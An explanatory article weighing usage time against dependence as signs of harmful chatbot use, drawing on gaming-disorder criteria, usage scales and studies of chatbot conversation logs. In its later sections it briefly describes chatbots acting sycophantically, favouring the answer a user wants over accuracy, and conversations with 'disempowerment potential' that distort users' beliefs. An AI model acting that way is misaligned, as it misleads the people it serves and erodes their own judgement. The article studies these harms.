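# Time Spent Versus Dependence on the Model as Warning Signs of Harmful Chatbot Use

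## What do time spent and dependence on the model each measure?

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika for work, advice and company. A minority appear to come to harm. They may withdraw from friends, lose confidence in their own judgement or take up false beliefs that the chatbot has encouraged. Researchers, companies and lawmakers look for warning signs that would identify these users early. One possible sign is usage intensity, which is how much a person uses the chatbot. Another is dependence on the model (the trained program that produces the replies). A person is dependent when a chatbot has become their main or only source of reassurance, approval or belief, and their mood or judgement suffers without it.

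Time spent with a chatbot and dependence on it can differ widely in the same person, as two invented users show. Marek is a programmer who works with a chatbot for six hours a day and tests everything it writes. Joan uses one for twenty minutes a day. She asks it to approve every message she sends to her partner, and she no longer asks her friends. A rule based on dependence would flag Joan but not Marek, the reverse of a rule based on time.

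| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **High intensity** | Marek. Only the time signal flags him. | Someone who talks to a chatbot all evening and confides in nobody else. Both signals flag this person. |
| **Low intensity** | Someone who asks for a recipe twice a week. Neither signal flags this person. | Joan. Only the dependence signal flags her. |

### Usage intensity

Researchers measure intensity in minutes, messages, sessions or days, and the same people can rank differently depending on the unit. Joan's twenty minutes might be one sitting or forty visits of thirty seconds. If she made forty visits, she could be one of the product's most active users by number of visits.

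*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 US chatbot users aged 18 to 25 and found that the link between time spent and feeling dependent varied with how time was measured. The survey asked how long ago people had started using chatbots, whether their use had grown since, how often they used one and how long a single session lasted. Seventy-four respondents agreed that they felt dependent. They typically used a chatbot several times a day and said their use had "increased a lot", while the others typically used one several times a week and reported a small increase. The groups did not differ in session length by the researchers' fairly strict test. Because respondents described themselves at a single point in time, the survey cannot show whether frequent use came before or after the feeling of dependence.

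Surveys often ask people to choose from bands of time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used six, from less than ten minutes a day to more than three hours. Companies can measure use directly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) counted messages when they studied ordinary ChatGPT users, but minutes in an experiment that compared speech with text. Message counts are hard to compare between the two because someone typing may put several questions into one message, while someone speaking tends to ask them one by one.

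A heavy user is someone who ranks near the top in usage intensity, but there is no agreed cutoff. In the study of ordinary users, Phang and colleagues counted people as heavy users from the first day they were among the 1,000 people sending the most messages through Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, and kept them in that group afterward. In the experiment, they ranked participants by total minutes of use over 28 days and divided them into tenths. The experiment required only five minutes of use a day, so its top tenth may not resemble the product's heaviest users.

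### Dependence on the model

Dependence has two parts, which often occur together. A person depends on a chatbot for validation when its approval settles how they feel, and for belief when its word settles what they think is true. Joan depends on it for validation if she cannot feel comfortable with a message until it has approved the wording. She depends on it for belief if she asks whether her partner's short reply means anger and takes the answer as fact. Marek's testing protects him from depending on the chatbot for belief, because his code runs or fails regardless of what the chatbot told him.

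In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted messages from Replika and Character.AI users into 14 kinds of behaviour that may indicate excessive emotional reliance. They found at least one such behaviour in 72 transcripts. Users turned to the chatbot for comfort in 16 of these, treated its personal advice as trustworthy in 22, and let it settle an emotionally loaded question in 13, such as whether they were overthinking a worry about a relationship.

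In the survey of young adults, Milton and colleagues asked about 15 features of chatbot design. Only the way the chatbot validates or supports the user's thoughts and feelings set the self-described dependent group apart. The typical dependent respondent said this feature had somewhat increased their use.

The wording of a request can reveal how much judgement a user is handing over. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) separates requests for a verdict from requests for help with thinking. (LLMs, or large language models, are the programs behind current chatbots.) "Does this text mean that she is upset?" asks for a verdict, while asking for a few ways to read the same text leaves the user to choose. The paper's other categories follow the same distinction: a user can ask the model to judge a quarrel or to set out the considerations, to approve a decision or to list options,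 to write a message or to tidy a draft. One request for a verdict is little evidence of dependence, since people ask their friends the same things. Joan's case is different because she asks every time and has stopped asking anyone else.

Some real users have a habit similar to hers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say in romantic messages and appeared to send the chatbot's wording with little or no change. The study rates reliance on a scale that runs from habitual checking, through difficulty functioning when the chatbot is unavailable, to being unable to get through the day without it. Separate scales cover attachment, a strong emotional bond with the chatbot, and "authority projection", in which users place the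 chatbot's judgement above their own. Attachment is more closely related to validation, and authority projection to belief.

Three related terms have distinct meanings. Emotional dependence is the part of dependence that involves feelings, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Affective use is use for emotional support, companionship or expressing feelings, and is not necessarily a sign of trouble. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as use that someone struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life, an idea rooted in the diagnostic criteria for addictions. If Joan can easily stop after twenty minutes, her use doesn't meet that definition, even though she still depends on the chatbot for approval.

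Dependence has no natural unit, which is its main weakness as a signal. On factual tasks, researchers can say that a person relied too much when they accepted a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no such test for emotional support, and that a threshold based on amount would require someone to decide how much support is too much. They look instead for qualities such as compulsion, exclusivity and loss of autonomy. When reliance becomes bad for a person is partly an ethical question, so researchers can't answer it by counting behaviours alone.

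### General assistants and companion apps

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed for sustained social and emotional interaction, often through a character who acts as a friend or partner. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is designed for a wide range of tasks, but people do not always use either type as designed. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, only five of the 74 people who called themselves dependent reported using chatbots for companionship, so a search limited to companion apps would probably miss most people like them.

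An hour of use means different things on different products. On a general assistant, total time includes both coding and personal conversations. In the Claude data, software development made up roughly 40% of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues rated fewer than 1% of those as having moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", their term for features of a conversation that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. These are shares of conversations, not people, but they suggest that much of the time spent on a general assistant looks more like Marek's than Joan's.

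Legal definitions are based on the product's design. New York's law covers systems that simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, partly by retaining information from earlier conversations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). The law excludes systems that businesses use solely for customer service or employee productivity, and those used primarily for research or technical assistance, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. A general assistant that remembers a user's troubles from one week to the next is close to the line between the systems the law covers and those it excludes.

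### Why companies and lawmakers reach for time first

Time spent is the easier of the two to measure because the company's servers already record when messages arrive. Phang and colleagues list free data collection among platform owners' advantages. Minutes allow rough comparisons between products, and a regulator can write a number of hours into a statute.

Two US states have done so. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and its text is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, California's SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to remind the user at least every three hours to take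 a break and that the chatbot is not human. Neither Marek nor Joan would see a three-hour notice, because Marek is an adult using a technical tool and Joan stops after twenty minutes.

Detecting dependence means examining what people say. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises the concern that operators may have to analyse conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health to meet a different duty in the California law, the duty to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Searching for dependence would raise a similar privacy concern.

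Automation reduces the intrusion on privacy but doesn't eliminate it. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without any staff reading them. Suh and colleagues argue that operators could use their logs to infer why people use a chatbot, as well as how much. But software still has to process intimate text, and it makes classification errors that don't arise when measuring time spent.

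### Reading the evidence

A signal is evidence that harm may be present or coming, but it can occur without harm. Nguyen and colleagues recorded signals and harms separately. Of 114 transcripts, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour related to excessive reliance, while 10.5% contained a visible harm connected with the chatbot. Unrelated misfortunes that users mentioned did not count as harms. The transcripts came from volunteers, so the percentages do not describe users in general. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish potential from actual disempowerment, and compare the distinction to a doctor who has great power over a patient's choices but may use it entirely well. They also warn that their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets acting on a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

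Evidence about use comes either from self-reports, which can be inaccurate, or from device and company logs. One meta-analysis, described in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, found that fewer than 10% of self-reports of screen time came within 5% of the logged figure. But *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* followed 495 adolescents over three weeks and found that their reports of social media use for that period did not differ significantly from their phone logs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use AI on 33% of simple tasks but used it on 47%.

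People may be no better at judging how they use a chatbot than how long they use it. Of 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues, only 12 had correctly named the role in which they most often used the chatbot. As a group, they ranked asking it to make decisions fourth, but it came first in the logs. Logs are also incomplete. Joan's would show her requests for approval, but perhaps not that she has stopped talking to her friends, and a company can't see what she does on a competitor's product.

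A correlation between heavy use and loneliness has at least three possible explanations: the chatbot may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out the chatbot, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. A randomised experiment addresses this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, so that the groups differ systematically only in what the researchers assigned. In an experiment that 981 people completed, Phang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to have daily conversations that were personal, impersonal or open.

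The trial randomly assigned voice and topic, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the required five minutes a day. Those who began with less social contact used it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The trial can therefore support causal claims about voice and topic, but its findings about time are only correlations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with the MIT Media Lab, acknowledges this limitation.

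Three quantities measure how well a signal separates true cases from everyone else. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that are flagged. Specificity is the share of everyone else that is not flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Suppose a company looking for dependent users flags anyone above three hours a day. It would flag Marek, who isn't dependent, and miss Joan, who is. Lowering the cut-off to fifteen minutes would catch Joan and raise sensitivity, but it would also flag many users who aren't dependent, which would lower specificity.

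Precision depends on how common the true cases are as well as on the quality of the test. When Nguyen and colleagues tested software for detecting signs of reliance, they gave it one true example for every four others. Most of these behaviours are far rarer in real conversations, so the researchers caution against treating the measured precision as an estimate for everyday use, where a larger share of the software's flags would be false alarms.

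## What did research on games, phones and social media learn about time as a warning sign?

Long before chatbots, researchers studying games, phones and social media had to choose between counting hours and looking for other signs of trouble. Policy on gaming has mostly relied on hours. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: the time limits in Xbox and PlayStation parental controls, and China's limit of three hours a week for under-18s. The experts who defined gaming disorders did not base their definitions on hours.

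### The diagnostic criteria

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, lists "internet gaming disorder" as a condition that needs more research. The criteria for this disorder do not cover social media or general internet use, according to a fact sheet from the association. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, includes "gaming disorder" as a full diagnosis.

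*Internet Gaming Disorder in adolescence* compares the DSM-5 and ICD-11 definitions of disordered gaming. DSM-5 requires that a person meet at least five of nine criteria within 12 months and that the gaming cause clinically significant impairment or distress. ICD-11 instead requires impaired control, increasing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued or escalating play despite negative consequences. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the pattern must significantly impair functioning and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months.

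| DSM-5 criterion | Closest part of the ICD-11 definition |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with games | None |
| Irritability, anxiety or sadness when unable to play | None |
| Needing to spend more and more time playing (tolerance) | None |
| Failed attempts to control playing | Impaired control |
| Loss of interest in earlier hobbies | Gaming takes precedence over other interests and daily activities |
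| Continued excessive play despite knowing of psychosocial problems | Continuation or escalation despite negative consequences |
| Deceiving family members, therapists or others about the amount of play | None |
| Playing to escape or relieve a bad mood | None |
| Putting at risk or losing a relationship, job or educational opportunity | Significant impairment of functioning |

Neither list sets a number of hours. The DSM-5 criteria mention a need to spend more and more time playing, lies about the amount of play and "excessive" use, but a person could play for five hours every evening without meeting any of them. However, Ballou and colleagues point out that the manual's description of the disorder mentions 8–10 hours or more a day, or at least 30 hours a week.

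Some of the DSM-5 criteria could also describe an enthusiast. Someone who has just taken up chess may think about it at work, want to play more each week and use it to forget a bad day. *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* questioned a panel of experts in repeated rounds to look for agreement. The panel judged that tolerance and escapism could not distinguish problematic from unproblematic gaming. It rated the ICD-11 guidelines highly, except for the one about losing interest in other activities.

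### High engagement and addiction

The experts' objection has a basis in earlier research on game players. For *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, Charlton and Danforth (2007) gave an online questionnaire to 442 people who played a massively multiplayer game, in which large numbers of players share one virtual world. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. The questions about addiction formed two groups, rather than the one group expected if addiction were a single thing.

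Charlton and Danforth call one group the core criteria: conflict with other people or within oneself, withdrawal symptoms, relapse after trying to stop, and play that dominates a person's behaviour. They call the other group the peripheral criteria: thinking about the game a great deal, wanting to play more, and feeling a buzz from it. They used the core criteria to measure addiction and the peripheral criteria to measure high engagement, which is not an illness. The pattern of answers suggested that people meet the peripheral criteria first, so high engagement could be a stage on the way to addiction for some players and a stable state for others.

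A similar division appears in social media use. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) tested two widely used questionnaires on 2,761 adolescents in Spain. For both, a model that separated peripheral criteria (preoccupation and tolerance) from the other, core criteria fitted the answers better than a model with a single addiction score. Adolescents with higher core scores reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Those with higher peripheral scores reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and greater life satisfaction and self-esteem.

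The researchers estimated both links together, so that last result compares adolescents with similar core scores. Among those equally troubled by conflict and failed attempts to cut down, the more preoccupied ones felt better. This doesn't show that preoccupation protects anyone, and the peripheral score rested on only two questions in each questionnaire. Still, combining enthusiasm and distress in one total loses information. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues cite a satirical study that applied the usual approach to measure addiction to spending time with friends offline, and it classified 69% of participants as addicted.

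A much larger study of gamers supports the same conclusion. Almost 19,000 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany completed a checklist of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, according to *Internet Gaming Addiction*, an editorial published alongside the research. In *Internet Gaming Disorder*, Przybylski and colleagues reported that the proposed disorder was strongly linked to engagement with games, but that its links to physical, social and mental health were "decidedly mixed".

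In *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017) warned that researchers were classifying more and more ordinary leisure activities as possible addictions, and that the field would lose credibility if they continued. Their definition requires significant and persistent functional impairment, and excludes hobbies and passions that a person pursues persistently but largely controls. Under this definition, someone who games every night is not addicted, however many hours they play, if they keep up with work and friends and stop when they need to.

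Critics objected most to another exclusion, for behaviour better understood as a way of coping. One argued that drinking to cope does not rule out a diagnosis of alcohol addiction, so gaming to cope should not rule out a diagnosis either. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017) conceded part of the point in their reply, *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0*, and narrowed the exclusion to a "temporary coping strategy as an expected response to common stressors or losses". Long-lasting coping that damages a person's life could now count as an addiction. The psychologist Mark Griffiths also said researchers had demonstrated tolerance and withdrawal in video gaming. Billieux and colleagues did not concede this, replying that it may be true only if "tolerance" means wanting to do something more and "withdrawal" means being reluctant to give it up.

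### Self-reported and logged time

A more basic problem is that much of the older research on screen time relied on people's own estimates of their use. The meta-analysis *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had collected both estimates and logs. Across 66 comparisons involving about 52,000 people, the correlation between the two was 0.38, so estimates accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

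Parry and colleagues also checked whether the estimates were right on average. A group's average estimate fell within 5% of its logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. The "fewer than 10%" figure in the previous section comes from this result, so it describes groups, not individuals. Groups overestimated in 23 comparisons and underestimated in 23, so no simple correction would fix the older data.

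Most of these comparisons concerned phones, and only one of the 66 concerned games. Ballou and colleagues describe two gaming studies with similar results. *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* players reported only about 30 more minutes of play for each extra hour logged. Among *EverQuest 2* players, the correlation between estimated and logged time was 0.37.

Errors in self-reported time could have hidden real links in older studies or created false ones, depending on the kind of error. Suppose that logged time has a correlation of 0.30 with depression, and that people's mistakes about their time are unrelated to their mood. A survey using self-reports would then find a correlation of only about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.38), and a small survey might miss the link. But if depressed people tend to overestimate their use, a survey could find a link between time and depression where the logs would show none.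 Parry and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy varies with both how much people use a device and how well they feel. Ballou and colleagues cite findings that more depressed people tend to overestimate their smartphone use. Older findings that rest on self-reports alone are therefore in doubt, whether they showed harm or no harm.

Logs are also imperfect, since they can count an app running in the background as active use and they miss use on other devices. Parry and colleagues still consider them more reliable than memory.

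In the same meta-analysis, Parry and colleagues compared questionnaires about problematic use with logs in 40 cases, covering about 5,500 people, and found a correlation of 0.25. Logged use accounted for about 6% of the variation in problem scores, and the result was fairly consistent across studies. The weak correlation could mean that the questionnaires are poor, but Parry and colleagues lean towards the explanation that they measure something distinct from use in general.

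### Playtime and well-being on the Nintendo Switch

Data on time are better for games because some companies have shared their logs. Ballou and colleagues recruited US adults who played on the Nintendo Switch console and, with their consent, obtained their playing records from Nintendo of America. The final sample of 703 people had played 150 games for a total of more than 140,000 hours. Participants also completed well-being questionnaires, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5.

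The main analysis compared people by how much they had played over the previous two weeks, adjusting for age, gender, education and employment.

| Outcome | Difference in score per extra daily hour of play | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Current mood | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Depressive symptoms | −0.06 | −0.19 to 0.07 |
| General mental well-being | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |

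Every interval includes zero, so the study found no evidence that playtime predicts well-being. Evidence that it doesn't would require an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. Ballou and colleagues chose 0.06 points per daily hour of play. Earlier research suggested that people notice a change of about 0.3 points, and US adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so most people wouldn't notice an effect below 0.06 per hour even if they spent all their free time on games.

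All four intervals extend beyond 0.06 in at least one direction, so the equivalence tests were inconclusive. Most of the uncertainty is about possible benefit. The intervals for mood and general well-being exclude a decline as large as 0.06, and the one for depressive symptoms only just allows an increase of that size. Life satisfaction is the exception, since its interval allows a decline of 0.12 per daily hour. Ballou and colleagues repeated the analysis for 12 periods, from the last hour to the last year, and again found neither a clear link nor proof that none exists. They think play is unlikely to have meaningful effects that last more than two hours afterward. This is a reasonable reading of the pattern, but the tests don't establish it.

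The study provides little evidence about heavy users. More than half of the sample had no logged play in the two weeks before the survey, and the top tenth averaged only an hour a day. The logs covered only games published by Nintendo and its close partners, which made up 63% of the group's Switch playtime, and participants used 2.8 gaming platforms on average. Someone with little logged play might have spent every night playing on a PC. Ballou and colleagues cite another study using logs, of high-intensity *Rainbow Six Siege* players, which also found no link between playtime and quality of life. A newer dataset, *Open Play*, combines Nintendo, Steam and Xbox records for about 2,000 people and 1.5 million hours of play, so researchers can now follow the same person across platforms.

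One measure in the Switch study did predict well-being. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how far gaming supported or interfered with five parts of their lives, including work or school, social life and daily routines. Each extra point on this "life fit" scale was associated with a difference of about 0.24 points in well-being, regardless of how much the person played. That is three times the largest playtime figure in the table, although a point on a rating scale and an hour a day are not equivalent units. The direction of cause is also unclear, and Ballou and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel low may be quicker to blame their games. They also had not validated the scale.

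### The case for time

A day has 24 hours, so very heavy use has to replace something. On a working day, eight hours at work and eight hours of gaming leave only eight for sleep, meals, travel and friends. WHO's *Inclusion of “gaming disorder” in ICD-11* (2018) lists sleep deprivation and lack of physical activity among the health concerns associated with gaming, separately from the disorder itself. WHO also advises players to be alert to how much time they spend gaming. This kind of harm does not require addiction, since a player who is fully in control can still be too tired to drive safely.

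The WHO's ICD-11 has a category separate from gaming disorder, hazardous gaming, for patterns of play that appreciably raise the risk of harm. Its definition, as reproduced in Find-A-Code's *QE22 Hazardous gaming* (2026), includes the frequency of gaming and the amount of time spent among the possible sources of risk. Hours can therefore count towards a judgement of risk, but they are not part of the definition of gaming disorder. John Saunders of the University of Queensland (2024) argues that ICD-11 lacks a category between the two, for people whose gaming has already harmed their health but who are not addicted.

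Addicted players also tend to play more. Charlton and Danforth found that players who met the core criteria played significantly more hours per week than those who met only the peripheral ones. Lehenbauer-Baum and Fohringer (2015), in *Towards classification criteria for internet gaming disorder*, found the same difference between addicted and engaged players in a German sample of *World of Warcraft* players. Both studies compared addicted players with other enthusiasts, which is a harder test than comparing them with people who rarely play.

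The effect of playing time may also change past a threshold. A Japanese study of more than 97,000 people found that video games improved mental well-being but that the benefits began to decline after three hours of play a day, according to a summary in the Game Industry Library. Declining benefits don't necessarily mean harm, and the data come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when games may have been unusually helpful. But an analysis that fits a straight line to data from casual players could easily miss a change that begins at three hours.

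Because addiction is rare, hours of play are a weak way to identify addicted individuals, even if the two are associated. Lehenbauer-Baum and Fohringer classified only 3.1% of their players as addicted. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 players, 300 of them addicted, a rule that flags the 1,000 who play most might catch 240 of the 300. Its sensitivity would be 80%, but its precision would be only 24%, because the other 760 flagged players would not be addicted. Such a rule might be good enough for deciding whom to ask about sleep and work, but it would be a poor basis for restricting accounts.

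### From games to chatbots

The distinction between engagement and addiction applies readily to chatbots. Marek, the programmer who uses one for six hours a day, may think about it over dinner and use it more every month. Those are peripheral criteria for addiction, and many satisfied users of a tool that keeps improving would meet them. The young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey who felt dependent also said their use had increased a lot, so growing use can accompany either engagement or addiction. Questions about failed attempts to cut down, or about damage to work and relationships, would better distinguish the two.

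The same measurement problems also apply to chatbots. People's estimates of their own use can be inaccurate, and one company's logs leave out time spent on other companies' products. But a chatbot company has an advantage over Nintendo because its records include what users wrote as well as how long they stayed.

A game displaces friends by taking up the time a person would have spent with them, but a chatbot can also do so by meeting needs that friends used to meet. If Joan asks a chatbot whether her partner is angry, the exchange takes two minutes, and she no longer has a reason to call anyone. Studies that measure displacement in total hours would miss this.

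Seeking comfort is also harder to interpret. Relieving a bad mood is one of the DSM-5 criteria, but the experts who appraised them thought it could not identify problem gamers. In the study of Spanish adolescents, however, using social media to escape bad feelings belonged with the core criteria, alongside conflict and relapse. The same disagreement applies to affective use of a chatbot. The narrower coping exclusion offered by Billieux and colleagues suggests one approach, which is to consider how long the use lasts and what harm it does. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for three weeks after a bereavement is coping with a loss in an expected way. If the habit lasts for two years and they have stopped seeing their family, the exclusion no longer applies.

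The largest gap concerns what users come to believe. Unlike a game, a chatbot can tell someone whether to leave a partner or whether colleagues are plotting against them. It does so in reply to the user's own account of events, and it may favour the answer the user wants. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. None of the nine DSM-5 criteria covers a person who lets a chatbot make such judgements for them. If the criteria were adapted for chatbots, Joan might meet two of them, because she uses the chatbot to relieve anxiety and may feel anxious without it, but the threshold is five.

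## What counts as problematic use of a chatbot, and can it be measured?

Most attempts to measure problematic chatbot use borrow from research on earlier technologies. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies, nearly all surveys, and found that researchers had adapted questionnaires about social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes from research on games.

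### The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale

Yu, Chen and Yang published the scale in 2024, basing it on the DSM criteria for internet gaming disorder. Respondents rate 11 statements from 1 to 4, and higher scores indicate more problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues, reports on a 981-person experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Its version of the scale covers any chatbot and has five answer options instead of four. The table paraphrases the statements in that version and matches each with the closest DSM-5 criterion for gaming disorder.

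| | Statement | What it concerns | Closest gaming criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constantly thinking about the chatbot | Preoccupation | Preoccupation |
| 2 | Often opening it without having meant to | Control | None |
| 3 | Anxiety or irritability when it is unavailable | Distress without it | Irritability, anxiety or sadness when unable to play |
| 4 | Spending more and more time on it | Time | Tolerance |
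| 5 | Trying and failing to cut down | Control | Failed attempts to control playing |
| 6 | Losing interest in activities once enjoyed | Damage to daily life | Loss of interest in earlier hobbies |
| 7 | Putting off necessary tasks | Damage to daily life | Risking a job or education, in a milder form |
| 8 | Spending too much time on it despite problems | Time and damage | Continued excessive play despite problems |
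| 9 | Losing sleep through excessive use | Time and damage | None |
| 10 | Deceiving family, friends or therapists about the extent of use | Concealment | Deceiving others about the amount of play |
| 11 | Turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Relief from distress | Playing to escape or relieve a bad mood |

Three of the statements mention time, but none asks for a number of hours, so respondents decide for themselves what counts as excessive.

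Adding up the answers gives every statement equal weight. Suppose Marek, the programmer, thinks about his chatbot constantly, opens it out of habit and uses it more every month. If he gives those three statements a 4 and the rest a 1, he scores 20 out of 44. A student who has failed to cut down, puts off coursework and sleeps badly could also score 20. DSM-5 guards against this by separately requiring impairment or distress. Joan would probably score lower than either, because the scale, like the gaming criteria, has no item on letting a chatbot make judgements for the user.

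To validate a questionnaire, researchers check whether the questions belong together and whether the scores agree with other evidence. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave a translated version to 301 adults. The answers were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers move together, of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. But a model in which one underlying trait explains all the answers fitted poorly. Its CFI was 0.82, when researchers usually want at least 0.90, and its RMSEA was 0.178, when they usually want 0.08 or less. Tiring and İslamoğlu describe the fit as weak to moderate but still conclude that the scale is valid. They also used the same 301 people to identify the single trait and to confirm it, so the second analysis was not an independent check.

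Statements 1 and 2 had the weakest connection to the rest, as Yu and colleagues had also found in their original study. In the Turkish data, statements 5 to 10 had correlations of 0.62 to 0.82 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.37 with the first two. If the translation keeps the order in the table, thinking about the chatbot and opening it out of habit are only loosely related to failure to control use, lost sleep and deception. Charlton and Danforth found a similar division between engagement and addiction among gamers. Tiring and İslamoğlu suggest that future studies test a two-factor version.

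Little outside evidence supports the scale. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with a five-question scale of dependence on AI, but Dagnino and colleagues report that the components of that scale include fear of personal obsolescence and a need to maintain an up-to-date image. Scores on two questionnaires can also correlate without either one identifying people whose lives have suffered. Tiring and İslamoğlu did not compare scores with clinical interviews or usage logs. Their sample also contained few heavy users, with four in five people reporting zero or one hour of ChatGPT use, so it can't show where problematic use begins.

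### Questionnaires for emotional dependence

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence separately, with five statements from the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists developed to study dependence on other people. Respondents say whether they feel an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot distances itself, could bear to lose access, need it more than others need theirs, always need it to be available, and consider themselves emotionally dependent. None of the statements mentions time or neglected work. The wording is extreme, so someone with a milder attachment could disagree with nearly every statement.

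The two questionnaires still overlap, because anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable is a sign of both emotional dependence and problematic use. If both scores rise together in a study, some of the link may come from asking nearly the same question twice. Suh and colleagues left out two statements for this reason when they used an adapted version of the problematic-use scale in a one-year follow-up.

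Some newer questionnaires come closer to measuring the other part of dependence, relying on a chatbot for judgement. The LLM-D12, which *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) reproduces in English, has separate questions for instrumental and relationship dependency. One instrumental statement is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and another describes the model as the respondent's go-to for help with decisions. Joan would agree with both. But the instrumental set also includes feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with the model, and a contented user like Marek might agree with that too. Wu, Ni and colleagues designed a 22-item scale for students that separates emotional, functional and cognitive dependence from loss of control.

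Dagnino and colleagues found many scales that combine different things in one score. One study of dependence in learning asked whether people found it hard to stop using ChatGPT, whether it was like an intimate friend, and whether they always preferred it for finding information. The first question concerns control and the second attachment, but people may agree with the third only because they find the tool useful. Researchers also reuse scales to measure things the scales were not validated for, so two studies of "AI dependence" may measure different things.

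### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Another test of these questionnaires is whether people who feel dependent score highly on them. In the survey of 290 young adults, Milton and colleagues included questions from several existing scales and compared the 74 people who called themselves dependent with the other 216. They counted a question as separating the groups only if answers correlated significantly with self-described dependence and the groups differed by more than 0.7 of a standard deviation, a fairly large gap.

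Seven of the 11 statements in the table above appeared in the survey with almost the same wording, and all seven failed this test:

- constantly thinking about chatbots
- opening them without having meant to
- losing interest in other activities
- putting off tasks
- losing sleep
- hiding the extent of use
- turning to chatbots to relieve helplessness or anxiety

Questions from other scales also failed the test. These covered unsuccessful attempts to cut down, difficulty controlling use, interference with other activities and damaged relationships. The groups did answer some of these questions differently, but the differences were smaller. The result for hiding use is especially hard to interpret, because people who hide their use from friends may also hide it from researchers.

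The groups differed mostly on questions about need. Respondents who described themselves as dependent were more likely to say that they always needed chatbots to be available, relied on them too much, and felt uneasy, anxious or upset without them. They also more often reported becoming fully absorbed. Milton and colleagues list absorption under problematic use, but it is not among the 11 statements Fang and colleagues used.

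Even on these questions, agreement was low. The typical respondent who self-described as dependent chose 2 out of 4, on the "disagree" side, for "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales don't match young adults' experience of dependence. But many respondents may not have seen dependence as a problem. To avoid biasing the answers, the questionnaire included a note that some dependence is harmless, such as needing glasses to see.

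Problematic use also differs from dependence, since someone like Joan can depend on a chatbot and still stop when she needs to. The survey is therefore good evidence that questions about problematic use are a poor way to find people who feel dependent. It is weaker evidence about whether those questions find people who have lost control, because the survey may have included few of them.

Respondents described, in their own words, problems that the scales barely cover. Milton and colleagues grouped their accounts under chronic use, efficiency and delegation. Chronic use meant turning to a chatbot first, whatever the question. Efficiency meant saving time, often by moving from doing a task to checking it. Delegation meant handing over learning, decisions or the handling of emotions. One person felt they had to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Another, a programmer, had gone from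 writing code to reviewing it and noticed their skills declining. Marek's skills could decline too, even though he tests everything the chatbot writes.

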